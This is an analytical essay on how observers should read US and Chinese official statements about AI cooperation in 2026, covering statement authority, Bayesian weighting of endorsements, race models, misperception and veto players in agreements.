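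Speakers also adapt what they say to the audience. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing nations, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He was courting those nations at the time. An instruction to Chinese officials would usually be better evidence of intentions, because the officials would have to act on it.

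Trump could easily abandon his guardrails because he never said what they were, so nobody could show he had broken his word. A published threshold for reporting AI incidents would be harder to abandon, because companies would have built reporting systems around it and the other government could point to the breach.

Repetition adds evidence only if the second speaker could have said something else. Xinhua published the Chinese list of September's summit outcomes about half an hour after the foreign ministry did. Since Xinhua is a state news agency and was summarising an official release, an observer should treat the two texts as one statement.

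### How specialists grade Chinese texts

China specialists have turned some of these tests into a rough grading system. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), by Paul Godwin and Alice Miller, examines how the Chinese government warned rivals before using force, with close attention to the form of each warning. A formal statement by the government outranks one by the foreign ministry, which in turn outranks a spokesperson's answer to a journalist. In the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, an editorial outranks a signed article. Michael Swaine also uses a middle grade, "quasi-authoritative", for articles under pen names that stand for an institution.

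The form of a statement matters because the same words can appear at several levels of authority. *People's Daily* printed the warning "don't say we didn't warn you" in editorials before China's wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. It used the phrase again in May 2019, in a pen-name commentary suggesting that China might withhold rare earths from the United States. China did not cut off supplies that year, so an analyst who looked only for the phrase would have misread the warning.

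Xi's speeches and the plans of the State Council, China's cabinet, are the most authoritative Chinese statements on AI, while press commentary is among the least. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was pulling ahead. Those writers don't make policy, so their claim shows little beyond what editors were willing to print.

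The grades measure who endorsed a text, but a leader can endorse a lie. They also come largely from disputes about borders and war, in which officials reused a fixed vocabulary for decades, and nobody has a comparable record for AI.

A similar scale for American texts would put laws at the top, then executive orders, then White House fact sheets. Trump's social media posts don't fit this scale well, because they come from the highest official in the government but he can reverse them the next day.

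### What an unexpected endorsement adds

An observer also needs to ask how likely each speaker was to make the statement whatever the government intended. Suppose a foreign analyst thinks a government is equally likely to accept or refuse binding tests of its AI models. She can picture 200 versions of that government, 100 that would accept the tests and 100 that would refuse.

The foreign ministry endorses binding tests in 90 of the 100 versions of the government that would accept them. It also endorses them in 70 of the 100 that would refuse, because diplomats like to sound cooperative. If the analyst hears the ministry endorse the tests, she must be dealing with one of those 160 versions. The chance that the government would accept is then 90 in 160, or 56 percent, only slightly higher than the 50 percent she started with.

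A security agency dislikes outsiders examining its country's models. It endorses the tests in 60 of the versions of the government that would accept them and in 10 of those that would refuse. If the analyst hears only the agency's endorsement, the chance of acceptance is 60 in 70, or about 86 percent.

Hearing both the ministry and the agency endorse the tests should help more, but how much more depends on why both spoke. If each decided independently, both would endorse the tests in 54 of the accepting versions and 7 of the refusing ones, which puts the chance of acceptance at 89 percent. If a single instruction from the leader's office produced both statements, the agency would have spoken whenever the ministry did, and the chance would stay at 56 percent. An analyst who thinks these explanations equally likely should settle on about 65 percent, so suspecting coordination removes most of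 the value of the agency's support.

If the agency is free to speak and says nothing, the chance of acceptance falls to 31 percent, because it does not endorse the tests in 40 of the accepting versions and 90 of the refusing ones.

These numbers are invented, and a real analyst would have to guess them. But the example shows that the most important guess is how often the agency would endorse tests that the government meant to refuse.

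Bessent is a real but imperfect example. He wants tighter chip controls and has argued for the incident channel, so his support for the channel should count for more than support from an official who wants warmer relations with China in general. But he leads the talks, which gives him a personal reason to praise their results.

### When an opposition vouches for a government

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz made a related argument about democracies in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998). In his model, a government threatens a rival that can't tell whether the government would really fight. An opposition party knows about as much as the government does and decides publicly whether to back the threat. It wants to win the next election, so it has reason to attack a threat that is likely to fail but not one that is likely to succeed. The rival can therefore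 learn from the opposition's choice. The government also bluffs less because the opposition may expose it, and in the model this makes war less likely.

Schultz later illustrated the idea with the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France nearly fought over a fort on the upper Nile. Leading British Liberals publicly supported the Conservative government's hard line. Their support gave the French government good reason to believe the threat, and France withdrew.

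The argument assumes that the opposition wants something different from the government, knows enough to judge the threat, is allowed to dissent in public and suffers if it judges badly. The first two assumptions partly hold in China, where agencies have different aims and a ministry that tests models may know more about them than any opposition party would.

Public dissent is much rarer in China than in the United States. Chinese scholars could criticise the draft AI rule of 2023 because officials had asked for comments, but no agency is likely to attack an agreement that Xi has signed. An American opposition party can take power when a policy fails, whereas a Chinese official who predicted the failure may gain nothing and may have annoyed his superiors. An agency's endorsement is therefore most informative before the leaders have decided, when foreigners are least likely to hear it.

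Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that some autocracies can send believable signals because senior figures can punish a leader who backs down. She made an exception for regimes where the leader controls the careers of everyone who might remove him. Xi's purge of the high command has probably moved China closer to being such a regime.

The United States meets more of Schultz's conditions, but not all. Democrats in Congress can attack a deal freely, but they may know little about what Trump and Xi discussed in private. They also have a reason to criticise almost any deal, so if leading Democrats endorsed the joint guardrails after seeing the details, that would be fairly strong evidence that the guardrails were real.

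### Choices at home as evidence

When promises are easy to make, an observer can look at what a leader has done at home. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (2023), by Michael Goldfien, Michael Joseph and Roseanne McManus, examines this kind of evidence. In 1981, for example, President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and some of his officials believed this had made the Soviet government take him more seriously.

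The paper uses a mathematical model to predict which domestic choices should affect a leader's reputation abroad. The effect depends on how closely the costs of the choice resemble those of an international crisis, and on how important the domestic issue is relative to foreign policy. The paper then reports conjoint experiments, in which people judge leaders whose past choices vary at random, to isolate the effect of each choice. Many domestic choices significantly changed how people expected a leader to behave in a crisis, and there was some evidence that a few mattered as much as having fought in an earlier crisis.

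The experiments were about resolve, not about keeping promises to accept limits, so applying them to AI agreements requires a further inference. The reasoning about similar burdens still seems to apply. A leader who makes his own country's companies delay a product until it passes a safety test has already accepted part of the burden of an agreement on testing. China's compulsory model tests are therefore better evidence of willingness to accept such an agreement than a diplomat's speech, although they don't involve foreign inspection, which Chinese security officials may resist most. Trump chose a voluntary accord with American companies, which suggests that he would be reluctant to accept binding tests from abroad.

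### Is China seeking artificial general intelligence?

Analysts disagree about whether China is seeking AGI, partly because they weigh speakers differently. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that AGI has become a top priority of the Chinese Communist Party.

His evidence comes from several levels:

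- **National leaders.** The State Council's AI plan of 2017 included theory for general AI among its research aims. Xi led Politburo study sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025. At the first he urged scientists to enter unexplored areas, and at the second he told officials to seize the advantage.
- **Ministries and cities.** The science ministry and the Beijing city government backed a new institute for general AI in 2020. The city called for "new paths toward AGI" in 2023, and Shanghai announced its own programme in 2025.
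- **Companies.** Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, described AGI as a certainty and superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

Most of the explicit references to AGI come from the lower levels. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018 but thinks the speech presupposed an ambition to build AGI. That may be right, but a leader who only wanted China to make better AI would have given much the same speech, so it is weak evidence of that ambition. Wu's remark is also weak evidence, because a technology executive may promise AGI to investors whatever the party wants.

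The official summary of an April 2023 Politburo meeting is stronger evidence. It told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the standard Chinese term for AGI, and the Politburo is about as authoritative a source as China has. But the term can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. The leaders may well have meant that, since they met five months after the release of ChatGPT. Johnson's reading of a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry has the same weakness. Officials there discussed "general large models" alongside models for particular industries, which sounds more like a distinction between products than a plan to match the human mind.

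Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke took the opposite view in a 2025 article for The Wire China, arguing that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target and mainly want AI to help the economy grow. They cite a 2024 party resolution on economic reform, the AI+ plan, and the lack of any visible crash programme like the Manhattan Project. They also report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent.

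Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, agrees, but relies mainly on one unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university. The expert was speaking to foreigners at a meeting meant to promote cooperation, so he might have played down China's ambitions whatever they were. Even he accepted that the largest Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, and claimed only that the idea does not drive party policy.

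This side cites higher-ranking documents but depends heavily on what they leave out, and a government could keep a crash programme secret. The advisers also expressed their doubts in 2025 and may have changed their minds since.

Both sides cite the AI+ plan. Its measurable targets support the view that applications come first, since they include more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. An official carrying out the plan would know that his superiors would judge him on adoption.

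Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Xi's July speech promoted open-source AI, which would be odd if he thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. But October's draft export rule singles out the largest and most capable models, so at least two ministries now treat such models as strategic assets. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had passed the rule's computing threshold, which could equally reflect a shortage of chips or a lack of interest in building such large models.

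Several Chinese companies, a state-backed institute and some cities are seeking AGI, at least in name. China's leaders want frontier models that people use widely, but there is no good public evidence that they have set a date or budget for matching human abilities. Johnson's view would become much more convincing if they took scarce chips from companies that deploy AI and concentrated them on one enormous training run. Leaders who mainly want adoption would give up less in an agreement to limit the largest training runs than leaders who want AGI.

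### Two summits and the accounts of them

The official accounts of the September and November summits show how readers can mistake differences in wording for differences in commitment, and vice versa.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue | Wording |
| Next round (September) | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" | Wording |
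| Incident channel (September) | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one | None in substance |
| Limits on AI (November) | Trump: the leaders agreed on joint guardrails | Xi: both countries should coordinate on safety | Commitment |
| Military AI (November) | Bessent: the leaders agreed to keep humans involved | No announced agreement | Commitment |

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. The White House announced that he and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House posted its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight in Washington on 25 September. Nearly seven hours later, Chinese officials posted an English list of the outcomes,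 *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which uses "AI" throughout. They had time to read the American fact sheet first, so they probably left out "super intelligence" on purpose.

Trump wrote that Xi had "seemed to like" the new name. NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* reported that, when journalists asked about it, an unnamed Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". A reply from an unnamed spokesperson is a low-ranking form of statement, and this one politely declined to confirm Trump's claim. Boursorama's *La Chine et les États-Unis conviennent de lancer un dialogue sur l'IA*, a French version of a Reuters report, rendered the reply as saying that Beijing appreciated the term. A reader who saw only that version could easily have thought that China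 had accepted the name.

For now the dispute is about wording, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI as a whole. If American officials later applied the term only to the most powerful systems, the dispute would be about what each government had committed to. An accident with an ordinary model might then count as an incident for China but not for the United States, since neither government defined "incident" in the September texts.

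Governments can also use the same words and still disagree. After the May summit, both governments spoke of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the accounts of the summit. In her reading, the White House was promoting practical deals, while the Chinese government was promoting a doctrine for the whole relationship.

The September texts match on the main AI commitments but contain little detail. In the Chinese list, the two presidents "give instructions" for officials to implement the trade outcomes, while the AI item contains no such instruction. The omission may be an accident of drafting, but a Chinese official who wanted money or staff for the incident channel would find less support in the AI item.

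It is also unclear which Chinese officials run the AI dialogue. The foreign ministry listed it separately from the trade outcomes, while the commerce ministry placed September's AI discussion within the trade consultations. If the trade negotiators run the dialogue, a collapse of the trade truce might end it too.

Trump narrowed the American commitment the day after the summit. He told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open its technology up to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His remarks are a reason to expect more progress on the channel than on testing. Comparing methods for testing models, which Bessent later said he wanted to discuss, could reveal much more about how a model works than a warning about an accident needs to.

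In November the accounts differed on substance. According to Xinhua's version, relayed by Global Times (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. That is a recommendation, whereas Trump and Bessent both described agreements. Xinhua did report that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan*, 2026), which makes the absence of joint guardrails from its account more significant. Trump may have taken Xi's general support for human control as a promise, or Xi may have promised something in private that he did not want to announce.

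Bessent also described the understanding about military AI inconsistently in one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then spoke only of major military actions. If an AI system chose the target of a single small drone strike, the broader version would require human involvement and the narrower one might not. Confirmation would be most useful from China's defence ministry or the Central Military Commission, because the PLA would have to follow the rule and its commanders probably have more reason than China's diplomats to resist it.

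## When the single-actor assumption is good enough, and how it misleads

An observer may sometimes be right to ignore these quarrels and conflicting announcements. Some theorists think factions have little effect on what a state does, because of pressure from other countries or the leader's power at home.

### Pressure from outside

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, gave the best-known argument for setting domestic politics aside in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from one another, so each has to look after itself. States that do this badly suffer, and others copy those that do it well. Waltz compared them to firms in a market, which come to resemble one another because those that ignore their costs go bankrupt.

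One of his examples was Soviet diplomacy. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917 preaching world revolution and scorning diplomatic custom. By 1922 Lenin was advising his foreign minister to avoid big words at a conference in Genoa, and during the conference the Soviet government made a deal with capitalist Germany.

A government can ignore this kind of pressure for years before it suffers any harm, and Waltz himself claimed to explain recurring patterns, not particular foreign policies. His theory gives good reason to expect that both the United States and China will want powerful AI in ten years, but no reason to expect an export rule in one week of November rather than another.

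### Power at the top

Other defenders of the assumption point to the leader's control over officials. In Allison's governmental politics model, policy results from bargaining among officials. Krasner (1972) objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* that the president chooses most of those officials, decides who comes to the meeting, and can ignore what they tell him. Departments get their own way mainly on matters the president doesn't care enough to follow. An apparent victory for one agency may therefore reflect the president's choice of whom to listen to.

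The Cuban missile crisis offers some support for this. Kennedy picked his own group of advisers and included Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who held no office at the time. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara favoured a blockade while the military chiefs under him wanted air strikes, so his post was a poor guide to his opinion. Krasner also worried about democracy, because if agencies make policy, voters can't sensibly blame a president for it, and he has an excuse whenever something goes wrong.

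Robert Art argued in a 1973 critique that shared beliefs and domestic politics often explained major decisions better than officials' posts did. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Among other things, they objected that the bargaining model neglects hierarchy, even though a president can give orders to his subordinates.

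The Megaspeed affair fits Krasner's account quite well, because the Commerce Department could delay the listing only until a scandal forced Trump to deal with it. But a president can follow only a few AI decisions closely, and he relies on subordinates to tell him which ones need his attention. Officials can also change their views after he chooses them, as Bessent and Lutnick did when they swapped positions on China after Trump had appointed them.

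### Would any faction race?

The AI version of the structural defence is that competition would drive any faction in power to race, so nobody needs to know which faction that is. It depends on five premises:

1. The country that builds the most advanced AI first gains a large and lasting advantage.
2. Every faction that could take power believes this.
3. Each of them would accept serious risks in order to be first.
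4. None of them could get the rival to hold back as well.
5. Whichever faction governs can get the country's laboratories to race.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that being first brings no lasting advantage, because knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to copy.

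The strongest argument that a lead would last is that AI could improve itself. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. But this is only a forecast, and the premise of a lasting lead, though unproven, can't safely be dismissed, because even four months could matter enormously if systems were improving themselves within weeks.

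The argument could still work if every faction merely believed in the advantage. In the United States, the belief crosses party lines. Arbel and Tokson quote Republican senator Ted Cruz and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer on the need to stay ahead of China. There is less evidence of such a consensus in China, whose leaders seem to care more about widespread use of AI than about being first to match human abilities.

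Factions that share the belief can still differ over how much risk to accept. Hegseth has said that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that an AI system's aims differ from what people want. Biden also wanted a large lead over China, but he ordered AI companies to report on safety, which made the government more likely to learn about a dangerous model before an accident. Trump rescinded that order soon after taking office.

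Rivals can sometimes get each other to hold back. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences while competing hard almost everywhere else. That year they also signed a treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet government secretly broke on a huge scale. How well each agreement held depended a good deal on whether anyone could detect cheating.

The premise about laboratories is more convincing when a government wants to race than when it wants restraint. Many frontier firms already want to move fast, so a government that wants speed can often leave them alone, but slowing them down requires finding out what they are doing and making them stop.

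The argument therefore supports the fairly weak prediction that both countries will keep investing heavily in AI whoever governs them. It is a poor basis for predicting how careful they will be.

The single-actor assumption could also become true because people believe it. Arbel and Tokson call the idea of a race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. If American officials assume that any Chinese leader would race, they will speed up, and Chinese officials who had argued for caution will find it harder to persuade their colleagues. An American analyst would then see a united China and conclude that the assumption had been right from the start. Arbel and Tokson don't measure how much of today's competition comes from the belief, and they accept that ordinary commercial pressure would remain without it.

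### A race model with one player per country

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race between development teams. An analyst can apply the model to the United States and China by treating each country as one team.

Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution level wins. The winner's precaution level is also the probability that its AI is safe. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A safe win by another team is worth 1 minus *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

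Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader took full precautions, the follower could win by setting its own just below 0.8. That would be worth almost 0.8 to the follower, compared with 0.2 if it let the leader win. So the follower cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. This stops when the leader's precautions have fallen to 0.25. The follower could then win only by going below 0.05, which would be worth less to it than the 0.05 (0.25 times 0.2) it gets by letting the leader win. So the leader wins, with a 75 percent chance of disaster.

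In general, when capabilities are public, the leader's precautions equal the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.2 in the same example, the leader could take full precautions and there would be no risk.

In the paper, every team has the same enmity, but this calculation uses only the follower's. Suppose the follower is a country whose president has an enmity of 0.2 and whose leading firm has an enmity of 0.8. The risk of disaster is zero if the president sets the precautions and 75 percent if the firm does. An analyst who enters a single number for the country is assuming, perhaps without noticing, who controls safety there.

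The number of teams matters too. Suppose the two leading teams are American firms only 0.05 apart, the best Chinese team is 0.5 behind the leader, and enmity is 0.5 throughout. If each country is treated as one player, the American lead is large enough for full precautions. If the firms are treated as separate players, the leader's precautions fall to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. An agreement with China would not remove this danger, though a domestic safety rule might. However, two firms in the same country may mind losing to each other much less than losing to a foreign rival, and if the enmity between them is 0.05, the danger disappears.

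The model's most surprising result is that risk tends to rise as teams learn more about capabilities, including their own. With one player per country, anything one part of the government learns also reaches the people who choose the precautions. In a real country, a security service might learn how far the rival has got without telling the engineers.

Other conclusions don't depend on treating a country as a single actor. Whoever sets the precautions, a larger lead leaves more room for caution, and hostility makes cutting corners more attractive.

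### When the simplification does no harm

Treating a country as one actor is harmless when all its factions would make the same choice. No faction in Washington or Beijing would willingly give its own country's best AI model to the other country's military, so an analyst can predict a refusal without knowing who would make the decision.

The single-actor assumption is also harmless when one person can impose a choice and see it carried out, as when Xi decides to attend a summit. It can mislead when applied to an order that every Chinese laboratory must report its accidents, because compliance depends on people who may prefer to hide them. The four-power test helps to tell such cases apart.

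Sometimes the observer would respond the same way whatever the rival's internal politics. An American laboratory should protect its models from theft whether the thief works for a Chinese intelligence officer or a Chinese competitor. It would need to know which only to work out whom to complain to, or whether a promise from Xi would stop the thefts.

### Seeing too much unity

Jervis's ninth hypothesis on misperception is that governments tend to see others' behaviour as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is", and to underestimate how much of it comes from internal bargaining, misunderstandings, or subordinates who don't follow instructions. Allison's critics feared the opposite mistake, that observers would see too little central control.

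Jervis's main explanation is that officials know how messy their own decisions are but see only the results of another government's. They then construct a rational explanation for those results, even though they know such an explanation would not account for their own policies. Jervis noted a similar pattern in the US House of Representatives, where Democrats and Republicans each tend to think the other party is more disciplined. People also dislike admitting that an event doesn't fit their theory, so they interpret accidents to fit it.

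In the late 1880s the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands kept provoking each other. Each government tended to assume that the other's agents were acting on orders, and so became more suspicious. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign system could cause the same misunderstanding today.

A related hypothesis is that a government tends to mistake the position of the other side's diplomats for that of the other side's whole government, because it gets most of its information from them. In 1918, Allied governments wrongly believed that Japan was preparing to intervene in Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had talked mostly with Foreign Minister Motono, one of the minority of Japanese leaders who favoured that policy. In the 1960s, America's NATO allies may have overestimated American support for a shared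 nuclear fleet because they dealt mainly with the officials who wanted it. A foreign negotiator who hears about AI safety only from people assigned to the AI talks could similarly mistake their views for their government's.

Jervis illustrated these hypotheses with well-chosen cases and did not count counterexamples. His cases show that governments make this mistake and why it is tempting, but not how often they make it.

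### Seeing too much division

An observer can also mistake people doing their assigned jobs for people who disagree. Jervis advised leaders to keep devil's advocates, and suggested that the American government might have been less surprised in 1941 if someone had been assigned to prove that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor. A Japanese spy who obtained that person's memo could easily have reported that a faction in Washington expected war. Similarly, an American defence official who lists the dangers of an AI agreement may be doing so because the president asked.

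Negotiators have reasons to exaggerate divisions at home. A negotiator who blames hardliners can ask for a concession without seeming hostile himself, and his government may have planned for him to do so.

Perhaps the most damaging version of this error is waiting for moderates who have no power. In 1938, when Hitler was demanding the Sudetenland, part of Czechoslovakia, British military planners found the timing of any war hard to predict, partly because of the balance between Nazi "moderates and extremists". German officials did disagree, but Hitler could and did overrule the cautious ones.

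The Reagan administration made a similar bet in 1985 and 1986, when it secretly sold missiles to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon and strengthening moderates in Tehran. The kidnappers released three hostages, but militants in Lebanon seized three more. The moderates, if they existed as the Americans imagined them, did not change Iranian policy.

A reassuring conversation with a moderate at a conference doesn't show that this person can influence policy. Before relying on a moderate, an observer should look for a decision that the person has changed against opposition. For example, China softened its 2023 AI rule after scholars and companies objected to the draft, which is evidence that they had some influence.

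### The observer is divided too

The observing government's leaders and intelligence agencies may also interpret the rival differently from each other. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Yarhi-Milo, examines what evidence each group used to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews with former officials.

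| Case | Evidence that leaders used | Evidence that intelligence bodies used |
|---|---|---|
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1977–80 | Soviet interventions abroad, especially in Afghanistan | Soviet military strength |
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1985–88 | Soviet actions; impressions from meetings | Soviet military strength, and economic limits on it |
| Britain on Nazi Germany, 1934–39 | German actions; Hitler's assurances; impressions from meetings | German rearmament |

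American leaders disagreed about Soviet intentions. President Jimmy Carter concluded from the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 that the Soviet Union was expansionist. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had already reached that view from Soviet conduct in Africa, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought the invasion was an aberration with mainly defensive motives. American intelligence agencies also disagreed, but they all based their arguments on Soviet military power.

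Reagan changed his mind about the Soviet Union by mid-1988, after its troops began leaving Afghanistan and its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed competitive elections. He also cited the trust built during their four summits. The intelligence agencies did not revise their estimate until mid-1989. Personal impressions served Reagan well, but they badly misled Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, who wrote in September 1938 that Hitler "could be relied upon when he had given his word".

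Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who had judged the adversary correctly. The British evidence is weaker than the American evidence, because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the military chiefs had less reason to discuss intentions. All three cases involve Western democracies assessing dictatorships, since comparable records from the dictatorships were not available. They can't show how Chinese leaders and intelligence officers assess the United States.

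She found no sign that leaders' assessments simply reflected the interests of their departments. Vance and Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, defended their opposite views of Soviet intentions long after leaving office. This supports Allison's critics, who doubted that officials' posts determine their opinions.

If the same pattern holds for AI, American intelligence agencies will judge China's intentions largely by its chips, data centres and military purchases, while Trump will rely more on how Xi behaves when they meet. Chinese leaders who want to reassure "the United States" would then have to persuade two audiences. Postponing a very large training run might reassure the analysts but mean little to the president, while a warm summit could easily reassure the president but mean little to the analysts.

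## How internal division can make an AI agreement fragile

An AI agreement between American and Chinese negotiators still needs the cooperation of people who took no part in the talks. A legislature may have to approve funding, a ministry may have to write rules, and companies may have to report accidents they would rather keep quiet about. Any of them can cause a commitment to fail, even if both leaders meant to keep it.

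### Putnam's two-level game

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described national leaders as playing two games at once. Foreign leaders sit across one table, while ministers, legislators, agencies and interest groups sit around the other. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then groups in each country accept or reject it. Putnam calls this second step ratification, a term he uses for much more than a vote in parliament. For example, a trade union that refuses to cooperate with an austerity programme has in effect declined to ratify it. Domestic groups cannot amend the text alone, because the other country would also have to accept the change.

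A country's win-set is the set of agreements that people at home would accept. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so talks are more likely to fail if either win-set is small.

Two hypothetical countries, A and B, are negotiating how soon each must warn the other after a serious AI accident. A wants early warnings, and its domestic bodies would accept any deadline up to 60 hours. B wants time to investigate first, and its domestic bodies would accept any deadline of at least 24 hours. Both countries would accept anything from 24 to 60 hours, and if the negotiators choose the midpoint, the deadline will be 42 hours.

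Now suppose B's security service gains a say and won't accept less than 48 hours. The overlap shrinks to between 48 and 60 hours, and splitting the difference gives 54. B's negotiator gets a better deal because he has less freedom. He can truthfully say that he would like to accept 42 hours but could never get it past the security service. American negotiators made this argument to Panama in the 1970s, warning that a new canal treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. But if B's security service had insisted on 72 hours, no deadline would have been acceptable in both countries.

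Negotiators seldom know the other side's limit. If A's limit is equally likely to be 36, 60 or 84 hours and B can accept as little as 24, they always reach a deal, at 42 hours on average. If B's security service insists on at least 48 hours, the talks fail when A's limit is 36, which is one time in three. The deals they do reach average 60 hours, 18 more than before.

B's negotiator may also misjudge his own side. If he signs at 42 hours and the security service then holds every report for 48, B breaks the agreement although he meant to keep it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as distinct from voluntary defection, in which a government that could keep its word decides not to. One of his examples comes from the Kennedy Round, the trade talks of the 1960s. American negotiators promised to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the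 change.

Putnam thinks the American separation of powers makes such failures more likely and foreign partners warier. A partner that doubts the other side can carry out an agreement will demand better terms for signing it, so it also has a reason to exaggerate its doubts.

### Four consents or one

Suppose an AI agreement needs the consent of four bodies, and each independently consents with a probability of 0.8. All four would consent only 41 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a single leader with the same probability.

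An agreement's fragility also depends on how many people or bodies must agree to cancel it. If four bodies must all agree, and each would independently do so with a probability of 0.3 in any year, the chance of cancellation is less than 1 percent a year. If a single leader with the same probability can cancel it alone, the chance is 30 percent. The table compares three arrangements over three years.

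| Chance that the agreement is in force | One leader signs and can cancel | Four bodies must sign, and four must cancel | Four bodies must sign, but one leader can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 41% | 41% |
| After one year | 56% | 41% | 29% |
| After two years | 39% | 40% | 20% |
| After three years | 27% | 40% | 14% |

It is easier to sign an agreement with a single leader, but in the table, the country with four bodies is more likely to have one in force by the third year. The worst arrangement requires many people to approve an agreement but lets one person end it, and American treaties come close to this. Two-thirds of senators must approve a treaty, but President George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 without asking them. Agreements that skip the Senate are closer to the single-leader case. President Barack Obama never submitted the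 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a treaty, and Trump left it in 2018.

Four real bodies would not decide independently. If all four follow the leader, they consent or refuse together, and the agreement passes 80 percent of the time. If their objections never coincide, perhaps because every concession that wins over one body upsets another, it passes 20 percent of the time. A good negotiator also improves the odds by rewriting the text until the most reluctant body can accept it.

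The calculation also treats an agreement as in force until somebody cancels it. In practice, one agency can ruin an agreement by doing nothing, without anyone's consent. This matters a great deal for China, where many people have to carry out an agreement that one man can sign.

### Evidence from trade agreements

A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed before a policy can change. Political scientists have tested the effect of veto players mostly on preferential trade agreements, in which countries lower trade barriers for each other.

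Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse, in *Vetoing Co-operation*, began with a model in which two leaders bargain over a policy that can take any value on a line, such as a tariff. If the existing policy lies between the values they prefer, any change would hurt one of them, so they leave it alone. A domestic veto player widens the range of policies left alone if she opposes change more than her leader does, and makes no difference if she is keener on the agreement than her leader. Adding a veto player therefore never makes agreement more likely.

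To check that this holds when preferences vary, they simulated 500 countries with between one and six veto players each, counting the leader. They drew everyone's preferences and the existing policies at random, then paired up the countries. Agreement became less likely as the number of veto players rose. Under their assumptions, the chance of agreement is 2/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of veto players in both countries together, because agreement requires the existing policy to be the highest or lowest of *n* + 1 random points. Two leaders alone agree 67 percent of the time. If one of the countries has four veto players, the figure falls to 33 percent, and if both do, to 22 percent. Each added veto player lowers the chance by less than the one before, because a new player can block a deal the others would accept only if its preferences are more extreme than all of theirs.

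Real countries show the same tendency. *Vetoing co-operation* (2007) covers 194 countries from 1950 to 1999. Countries with more veto players were significantly less likely to sign trade agreements, after controlling for various political and economic factors. In *Votes, Vetoes, and Preferential Trading Agreements*, Mansfield and Milner (2010) extended the period to 2005, looked at ratification and reached the same conclusion. They stress that dictatorships have veto players too, since a dictator may depend on the military or local leaders.

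These results are a fairly weak guide to AI. Trade agreements are numerous, and the industries that stand to lose from them often know it in advance. The United States and China have almost no AI agreements. The measure of veto players also relies heavily on legislatures and parties, so it would leave out an American export office or a Chinese security service. Most importantly, both studies examine whether countries enter an agreement, not whether it lasts.

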